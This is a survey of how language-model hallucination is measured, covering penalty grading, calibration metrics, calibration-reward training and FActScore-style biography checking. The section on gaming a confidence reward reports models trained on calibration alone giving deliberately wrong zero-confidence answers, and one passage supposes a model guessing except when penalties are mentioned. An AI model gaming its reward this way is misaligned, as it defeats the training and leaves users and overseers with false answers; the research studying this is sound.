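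Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also scores the same answers in a way that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and by that measure the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The difference between accuracy and average score is the share of questions answered wrongly, which fell from about 44% to about 14%.

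Telling GPT-5 about the 1-point penalty, without the safeguard, raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But under penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still far too few, and would have scored higher by declining every question.

For open rubrics with no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picks the better of two answers and never declines. Scores improved here too, but this only shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, because the model never declined to answer.

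### Objections to the argument

More accurate models give fewer false answers. If Model A got 95 questions right, it would give 5 false answers instead of 40. But Kalai and colleagues argue that better models won't eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, whatever a model's size or access to search. Right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing on those questions.

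*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. The paper lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second question wrong, and so on, which means every model is wrong at least once.

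Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a model could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The proof of inevitability counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it shows only that no model can answer everything correctly. Whether every model must hallucinate therefore depends on whether refusals count as hallucinations. The ranking of Models A and B also reversed depending on whether refusals counted.

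Another objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Artificial Analysis (2025) says in its launch statement for AA-Omniscience that attempts which might fail can be useful in some tasks, such as coding. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, so a low confidence threshold makes sense. A false statement about a lift's capacity limit could do much more harm. To address this, Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several stated thresholds.

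But ordinary users rarely state a threshold, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. A model could learn to decline when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess in normal conversation. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, so researchers would need a separate test without that instruction to measure its usual caution.

Whether grading causes models to guess is hard to establish. Kalai and colleagues attribute many errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but they argue that it fails to because of how models are graded. Mohsin and colleagues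 also treat grading as one of four causes, alongside theoretical limits, flawed training data and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

Neither of Kalai and colleagues' papers directly tests whether benchmarks affect developers' choices, though the effect is plausible. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% shows that a developer can produce a model that rarely guesses while accuracy benchmarks remain common. There is better evidence, from studies in which models state how sure they are, that rewarding only right answers during training makes models overconfident.

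### Measuring stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibrated confidence is useful because each user can choose a confidence threshold and ignore answers below it.

The Brier score measures the error of each stated confidence. If q is the confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

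Brier score = average of (q − a)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Lower is better.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and calculate

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

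Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, and five with 50% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. The Brier score is 0.29.

A model can have a low ECE and still hallucinate often. If Model A stated 60% confidence in each of its 100 answers, its ECE would be 0, because 60 of them are right. The other 40 would still be wrong, and the stated confidence wouldn't distinguish them from the right ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0 for a model that stated 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones.

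### Training on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) used HotpotQA to train a model to state its confidence. Its version of the dataset, HotpotQA-Modified, supplies eight paragraphs per question. A third of the questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. A model should therefore be less confident when it can't find the evidence.

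They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 of these questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also stated a confidence and lost points for its Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out as

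p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The next table gives results for HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs to choose from, and averages over six other question sets in trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

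| Version of the model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

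The calibration term cut expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also calibrated the model better than training a second model to judge the first one's answers, which takes more compute to run.

The results on the other sets help test whether right-or-wrong scoring causes overconfidence. Rewarding only right answers raised ECE on those sets from 0.40 to 0.46, while adding the calibration term lowered it to 0.21. The two trained copies started from the same model, so the reward probably caused the difference. But these results come from one small model, and an ECE of 0.21 still means that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points across the bins.

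The new reward also did not make answers on HotpotQA more accurate, and 37.9% were still wrong. Users would see fewer false answers only if someone used the stated confidence to filter them out. The model rewarded only for right answers gave confidences with an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, so they would be useless for this. The calibrated model's confidences reached 0.69, so a filter using them would remove more wrong answers than right ones but would still make many mistakes.

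### Gaming a confidence reward

If a reward depends only on calibration, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset they used.

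Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if the calibration term isn't too heavy. With a weight of k, the reward is a − k(q − a)², and a model that states its true chance of being right expects

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, this is p², as in Damani and colleagues' reward, and is never negative. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so with k = 2 the model scores better by giving one whenever its best answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

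Tan and colleagues tested both weights on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified, which removes two of the ten paragraphs at random.

| Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Calibration term with k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Calibration term with k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

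Doubling the weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. On the original HotpotQA, with all the paragraphs in place, accuracy barely changed (65.1% against 65.7%), so a developer who tested only on that dataset could miss the problem.

Tan and colleagues also prove that Kalai and colleagues' penalties can be combined into rewards that a model can't game in this way. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and a grader treats the model as answering at every threshold t below c and declining at every threshold above. At each threshold, the grader applies a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, then weights the score by 2(1 − t) and adds up the results. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is Damani and colleagues' reward.

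Whether giving up counts as gaming depends on what researchers want from the model. Some of the responses that Tan and colleagues cite as evidence of gaming were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Their grader marks this response wrong, but if the paragraphs lack the necessary facts, the same kind of response would earn full credit on SQuAD 2.0.

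## Biography generation and the FActScore measure

The answer to a HotpotQA question can be a single name, so there is only one claim to check. A biography may contain 30 or 40 claims, some true and some false, and the prompt doesn't specify which claims to include.

### Why biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because most claims in them are specific. Anyone can look up a birth year or a former employer, but two careful readers could disagree about many of the judgements in an essay on whether a reform succeeded. Wikipedia also covers so many people that it is enough on its own to check most claims. Its subjects range from the world-famous to the barely known, so researchers can see what a model does as its knowledge runs out.

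### Other biography tests

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested a hallucination detector that compares a passage with 20 others that the same model writes on the same subject, on the theory that invented details vary from one passage to the next. They needed texts with natural errors, so they had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. They took the subjects from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure ones.

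Annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences. They found 27.0% accurate, 33.1% partly false ("minor inaccurate") and 39.9% entirely made up ("major inaccurate"). Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and they disagreed fairly often about how wrong a sentence was. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were combined.

Researchers still use these passages to compare detectors, as Besta, Paleari and colleagues did in *CHECKEMBED* (2024). But 73% of the sentences contain an error, so a detector that does well on them may do much worse on text from a newer model that makes one mistake per page.

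Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with facts from Wikipedia about 524 well-known computer scientists. They had ChatGPT write a biography of each scientist, then gave it the biography and one Wikipedia fact at a time and asked whether the two were consistent. ChatGPT could answer yes, no or uncertain, and they ignored the uncertain cases.

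This method is quick, but it misses invented claims. If a biography credits someone with a prize they never won, and no Wikipedia fact on the list concerns prizes, the error doesn't affect the score. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Omissions don't affect the score either, which complicates their main result, an increase from 66.0 to 73.8 when three copies of ChatGPT read and revised each other's biographies. The researchers observed that the copies tended to drop facts they disagreed about, so some of the gain may come from omitting facts.

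FactualBio is the dataset of 150 hand-labelled claims in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Its 21 subjects have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, so GPT-4 was likely to make mistakes about them. The researchers used it to test semantic entropy on whole paragraphs, by turning each claim into questions and having GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Regenerating the whole biography wouldn't work, because one version might cover the person's family and the next their career. FactualBio is useful for comparing detectors but, with only 21 people, too small for ranking models.

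### The FActScore formula

Min and colleagues divide a biography into claims instead of sentences. In ChatGPT's biographies, sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Labelling such a sentence false ignores its true claims, while labelling it "partly supported" can lead to disagreements like those over the WikiBio passages.

For each biography, the measure is

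factual precision = (claims that the knowledge source supports) ÷ (all claims in the biography)

FActScore is the percentage of supported claims in each biography, averaged over the prompts to which the model responds. Suppose a model gets three prompts. It writes one biography with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another with 40 claims, 20 of them supported, and it declines the third prompt. Its FActScore is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. Pooling all the claims would give 29 out of 50, or 58%, because the longer biography would count for more. The declined prompt doesn't affect either figure.

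Scoring claims instead of sentences makes a large difference. The version of GPT-3 that wrote the WikiBio passages is the one Min and colleagues call InstructGPT. Only 27.0% of its sentences in the WikiBio passages were accurate, but 42.5% of its claims in Min and colleagues' test were supported, even though the WikiBio subjects were probably better known.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The second assumption is plainly a simplification, since getting someone's nationality wrong lowers the score no more than getting the title of a minor film wrong. The human study gives some evidence on the other two.

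### The human study

Min and colleagues picked 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They sorted candidates into five levels of fame and four regions, and sampled evenly from the 20 resulting groups. They measured fame by how often a person was mentioned in Wikipedia or how many views their page got, whichever was higher. People in the lowest level scored below 100, and those in the highest scored 100,000 or more.

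The researchers prompted three systems from 2022 and 2023 with "Tell me a bio of" and each name. InstructGPT split the responses into claims, and annotators corrected these, splitting 18% further and merging 34%. A second group, hired for their experience in fact-checking, searched English Wikipedia and labeled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost $4 per biography, or about $2,000 in all, so the researchers also wrote software to estimate the score.

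| System | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5 | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3 | 90% |
| PerplexityAI (with search) | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 | 88% |

Two annotators checked the same text for 10% of the data. The agreement rates in the last column include agreement by chance. If annotators used the three labels in the proportions shown, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.9 for InstructGPT, 0.8 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for PerplexityAI. These values would still indicate good agreement.

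Around 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, contrary to the first assumption, and only about a fifth were plain mistakes. One biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as does the title of his Wikipedia page, but the metal detector he patented had already existed for decades. Another called the actor Chadwick Boseman, who had produced one music video, a producer. Wikipedia was also occasionally inconsistent, for example dating the start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador to the Holy See to 2008 in one place and 2009 in another. Such cases are too uncommon in biographies to threaten the overall scores, but they would matter when comparing two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

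### Irrelevant claims count as failures

Claims labeled "irrelevant" still count in the denominator of the score, as ChatGPT's published results show. Wikipedia supported 50.0% of ChatGPT's claims when declined prompts are included as a category, and ChatGPT responded to 85.8% of prompts. Dividing 50.0% by 85.8% gives its published score of 58.3%, and this division removes only the declined prompts.

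Without them, ChatGPT's score would be about 50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5), or 64.5. InstructGPT would rise to about 49 and PerplexityAI to about 85. The ranking stays the same, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to about 21. (These figures are approximate because they come from averages, not from the counts for each biography.)

Annotators used the label for two different problems. One is a claim that depends on an earlier, unsupported claim. For example, a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia says that she appeared in a particular programme, a claim Wikipedia doesn't support, and adds that the programme is a TV show. The second claim is true but pointless without the first, so counting both as failures penalises one error twice.

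Other claims have nothing to do with the person in the prompt. One response to the prompt about John Estes describes the actor William Estes, so every claim in it is irrelevant. A reader who trusted that biography would be badly misled, so a low score seems right even if each claim is true of the actor. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant material, compared with around 1% for the other two systems. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt.

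### Obscure people and later sentences

All three systems did worse on less famous people, probably because training data contains less about them. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. Earlier studies of short questions had found the same pattern. A FActScore therefore depends heavily on who is in the sample, and a test limited to celebrities would have made ChatGPT look far more reliable.

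In the earlier studies, giving models a search tool largely removed the effect of fame, but PerplexityAI's score still fell by half for obscure people. Its search engine may have found little about them, or found someone else with a similar name.

Wikipedia's coverage could also explain part of the decline, because its articles on obscure people are short and may omit true facts. To test this, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people in the two rarest groups and searched the web for evidence. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. If the same share of all ChatGPT's unsupported claims about the rarest group were true, its score there would be about 24% instead of 16%. Because the sample is small, the share could be as high as 27%. Even then the score would be about 39%, less than half the score for famous people, so gaps in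 Wikipedia can't account for most of the decline.

The systems also made more errors later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest two causes. Biographies tend to open with a person's nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and move on to details that appear rarely. A model may also build on something false it has already written. The scoring probably adds to the pattern, because a claim made irrelevant by an earlier error must come after that error. The study doesn't separate these causes. A test with one-line answers would miss the errors that come later in a long response.

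### Unsupported is not the same as false

PerplexityAI could have scored close to 100 by copying the right Wikipedia page, so its score of 71.5 surprised the researchers. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims.

| What they found | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia gives 2020) | 13 |
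| Wikipedia doesn't mention something it probably would if it were true | The actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities | 7 |
| The claim is an opinion | Praise of Chadwick Boseman, copied from a journalist whom Wikipedia quotes | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, as the paper's own page confirms | 3 |
| The claim isn't about the person's life | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore | 1 |
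| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | The film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards | 1 |

Wikipedia directly contradicted fewer than half of these claims. The donations in the second row may well have happened, since few encyclopedia articles about actors list them all. The three claims listed as annotation errors were actually supported.

This sample allows an estimate of how much of PerplexityAI's output was demonstrably false. About 12% of the claims in its biographies were unsupported. If Wikipedia contradicted 13 out of 30 of these, it contradicted about 5% of all claims, or between 3% and 8% given the size of the sample. A FActScore of 71.5 implies a failure rate of 28.5%, but more than half of those failures were irrelevant claims, and many of the rest were unsupported but not contradicted.

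The gap is probably smaller for a model without search. PerplexityAI copied a lot of text, so many of its failures were stray quotations and material about the wrong subject. ChatGPT wrote without looking anything up, and the web search described above found no support for 27 of its 30 claims about obscure people. Most of those 27 were probably false, though the search doesn't prove it.

PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation didn't help readers spot unsupported claims.

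A more informative labelling scheme would separate claims that the source contradicts from those it doesn't cover. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a recipe for training models on synthetic text, does this in its own version of FActScore. A judge model compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. But the score is still the supported claims divided by all claims, so an inconclusive claim lowers it as much as a contradicted one. A biography with 6 supported claims, 1 contradicted and 3 inconclusive would score 60%, though the article contradicts only 10% of its claims. Reporting the percentage of claims with each label would show the difference and take no extra work.

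### Company results from 2025

AI companies still use FActScore's prompts but score the answers differently. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model o3 listed the claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt, then searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. The company reports an error rate, so lower is better.

OpenAI tested seven models without web access and OpenAI also published results for five of them with it.

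| Model | Error rate without web search | Error rate with web search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | – |

Search helped every model that had it, especially o4-mini. Without search, o3 and o4-mini made far more errors than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. This fits o4-mini's tendency to guess on SimpleQA. But the charts don't show how many claims each model made or how often it declined, so GPT-4o may have done better partly because it wrote less.

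The error rates of 41.7% for ChatGPT in 2023 and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking were measured differently, so they can't be compared directly. The first counts irrelevant claims and anything missing from Wikipedia as errors, while the second leaves out irrelevant claims and allows evidence from anywhere on the web. Models have almost certainly improved a great deal, since o3's error rate was more than six times gpt-5-thinking's on the same test, but it is harder to say how much they have improved since 2023.

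xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports results on 500 biography prompts for a model with web search and no extended reasoning. The company calculates the percentage of claims with major or minor errors in each response and averages over the responses. According to VentureBeat, the figure was 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions. xAI labels this number "FActScore" although lower is better. Read as Min and colleagues defined the term, it would mean that the evidence supported only 3% of Grok's claims.

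### MonperrusBench

One way to avoid the problem of incomplete sources is to have the subject of a biography check it. In *MonperrusBench* (February 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself. He reports testing 29 models between April 2025 and February 2026, although the paper's full table lists 33.

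Thirteen of the models in the table made no errors, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro Preview four and Grok 4 nine. The open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Most of the errors were plausible for an academic, such as the wrong year for his doctorate (2007 or 2009 instead of 2008), jobs at universities where he had never worked, and awards and software that weren't his. Grok 4's errors also included an interest in photography.

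Monperrus can check claims about himself that Wikipedia doesn't cover. When a model generates the claim that he enjoys photography, an annotator using Wikipedia can only label it unsupported, but Monperrus knows that it is false. He can also confirm a true detail that nobody has published.

The counts are harder to interpret because Monperrus didn't adjust them for length. The shortest response, from gpt-5-nano, had no errors. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had the most. Two errors in 10 claims is a worse rate than ten errors in 80, even though the raw count is lower. Qwen3-235B replied that it knew of no widely recognised person with that name. This reply contains no false claims about his life, but Monperrus rightly calls it a different kind of failure.

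Testing models on a single subject can show that they invent details, and what kinds. One false award is enough to prove that GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 hallucinates. An accurate biography is weaker evidence, because a model that made a mistake in half of its biographies would still have an even chance of getting this one right. Even if every claim were an independent test, 20 claims without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14% per claim. Monperrus concludes that accurate biographies are achievable, which is true of this biography, but his results don't measure how often those 13 models would be accurate about other people.

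He also isn't quite the average person he takes himself to represent. He isn't famous, but as a professional researcher he has a record of papers, staff pages and software that most people don't. Given the pattern Min and colleagues found, models would probably do worse on someone with less of a record. He plans to add other researchers, which would improve the estimate of the error rate but wouldn't show how models treat people outside academia.

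The test will also be hard to repeat. Only Monperrus can check the answers with full authority. His paper also prints many of the correct answers beside the errors, so a model trained on it could write his biography more accurately without becoming more reliable about anyone else.

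## How software checks the claims in a biography

Min and colleagues wrote software to estimate FActScore and used it to score another 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Most later tools for checking long answers follow the same procedure.

### One sentence, step by step

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and was not a food critic.

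A language model first splits the sentence into four claims: that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. Some tools then rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, because a claim taken from a later sentence that begins with "He" could be about anyone. FActScore's software has no such step, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) found that it turned part of a biography of Lanny Flaherty into the claim "His notable film credits include The Game."

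Next, a search program picks the five passages from Babbage's Wikipedia article that best match the claim. Another language model gets the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" There won't be a passage stating that Babbage wasn't a food critic, so the model has to answer "False" when the passages don't mention it. Wikipedia supports two of the four claims, so the sentence scores 50% if the model judges them all correctly. The software calculates the same percentage for each whole biography and then averages over biographies, as in the human study.

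### Different splits, different scores

The sentence about Babbage can score anything from 0 to 100%, even with a perfect judge.

| How the software splits the sentence | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves claims out | Mathematician | 100% |
| It separates every claim | French; mathematician; philosopher; food critic | 50% |
| It separates too little | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0% |

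A splitter can also add a claim that isn't in the sentence, such as that Babbage was a dancer, and this mistake then lowers the score of the model that wrote the biography.

To measure how the splitting method affects the score, Wanner and colleagues split 500 biographies from each of 12 models into claims in several ways and used the same judge throughout. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest came from a program that relies on grammatical analysis, which turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", a claim unlikely to be found in an encyclopedia. GPT-4 ranked first with every other splitter but third with this one, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

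When a language model split the plain text into claims, the average score varied only from 33.0% to 35.3%, while the number of claims per biography varied from about 20 to 44. Percentages are therefore fairly safe to compare across sensible splitters, unlike error counts. The absolute scores in this experiment are somewhat low because the biographies included refusals, which the software also split and checked.

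Newer evidence suggests that splitters seldom invent claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses and found only one that misstated the response. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Even an accurate split can lose the connection between two facts. One claim in Song and colleagues' data is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Software can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking that one contributed to the other. Some recent methods try to reduce the errors that splitting causes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to produce claims that suit the particular judge, and *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual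 elements within a sentence to depend less on a full split.

### How much context a claim needs

Replacing "she" with a name is often not enough to identify the person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson containing the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only as "Ann Jansson", evidence about an athlete of the same name could appear to confirm it.

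The test used 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else in Wikipedia. A judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on evidence about the right person.

| Form of the claim | All claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| As split by FActScore's method | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |
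| Rewritten with the prompt from SAFE, another checking tool | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Rewritten with just enough detail to identify the person | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Context helped, but the checker still accepted more than 60% of the unsupported claims. These names were deliberately ambiguous, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises with ordinary names.

Adding context can also cause errors. Suppose the software rewrites "The album was released in 2018" as "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source gives the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the claim even though the date was right. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett found such unnecessary additions in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. Their own method first prompts a language model to check whether several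 people share the name, then adds a single distinguishing detail, such as a profession.

### Two people with one name

A biography can be false even if every claim in it passes the check. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked an open Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name, and the year of death to a man of the same name in American football. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim on one page or the other, even though no such person existed.

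D-FActScore, an alternative to FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against that page alone. The comparison of the two measures used 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share. Models received five retrieved passages for each name, and people labeled 100 biographies from each of three models.

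| Model | FActScore (people) | D-FActScore (people) | D-FActScore (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which produced supported claims, but each of its biographies combined facts about 1.7 people on average while reading as if it were about one. ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for people with the same name. The software version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly, though it scored Llama eight points too high.

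FActScore's own software avoids some of these mergers because it retrieves passages only from the subject's article, but someone has to choose the right article in advance. A web search for "Dick Hanley" isn't limited to one article, so it doesn't prevent them.

### Where the judge goes wrong

ChatGPT with retrieved passages was the most accurate judge of single claims that Min and colleagues tested. They examined 30 of its mistakes, and in 70% of them the passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, a checker may need the whole article, not just five passages, to establish that an actor wasn't in a film. In another 17%, an irrelevant passage misled the judge, which gave the right answer when given only the relevant one. Only 3% were plain misjudgements of the right passage.

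Judge models can also rely on stereotypes. The architect Samuel Oboh is Canadian, according to the retrieved passage, but a Llama judge accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name.

To catch such errors, Min and colleagues added a test based on word probabilities. It hides each word of the claim in turn, uses Wikipedia text to estimate that word's probability, and rejects the claim if the average probability is too low. The combined checker accepts a claim only if both the judge and this test accept it. This checker correctly rejected the claim about Oboh.

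### How close the total comes

Min and colleagues report that their software estimates FActScore with an error of less than 2%. The next table shows the scores from each version of the software for the three systems in the human study.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Coin toss for each claim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, no passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
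| Llama with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama with passages and word probabilities | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages and word probabilities | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

The "less than 2%" figure uses whichever version of the checker came closest for each system. The combined Llama checker was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, and Llama with passages was off by 0.1 for PerplexityAI. No single version did this well on all three. The combined Llama checker was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, and ChatGPT with passages was off by 5.1 for InstructGPT, 6.8 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for PerplexityAI.

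Someone scoring a new model can't choose the best version of the software this way, because that requires the human score the software is supposed to replace. An error of five to ten points is more realistic. Min and colleagues recommend running both the combined Llama checker and ChatGPT with passages, and reporting how well their results correlate.

Scores from the two versions of the software had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant gap between them. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with one version and 59.9 with the other. The software is therefore much better at ranking models that differ widely in accuracy than at measuring how accurate any one model is.

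### Errors that cancel out

ChatGPT with passages is better at judging single claims than the combined Llama checker, yet its totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are further from the human ones. This is possible because opposite mistakes cancel in an average:

error in the score = (unsupported claims accepted − supported claims rejected) ÷ all claims

share of judgements that are wrong = (unsupported claims accepted + supported claims rejected) ÷ all claims

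Suppose a biography has 100 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 60. Judge A accepts 10 unsupported claims and makes no other mistakes, so it gives a score of 70%. Judge B accepts 15 unsupported claims and rejects 15 supported ones. It makes three times as many mistakes as Judge A, but they cancel out, so its score of 60% is correct.

The pattern was similar in the human study. Min and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well each checker found unsupported claims. ChatGPT with passages scored 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 on the three systems, and the combined Llama checker scored 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its totals. Llama's mistakes were more evenly balanced.

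Judge B's errors cancel out on this text because it accepts 15 of 40 unsupported claims (37.5%) and rejects 15 of 60 supported ones (25%). At the same error rates, on a better biography with 90 supported claims out of 100, it would accept about 4 unsupported claims and reject about 23 supported ones, giving a score of 71% instead of 90%. A checker validated on weak models can therefore underrate strong ones, which may be why the combined Llama checker scored PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, almost ten points too low.

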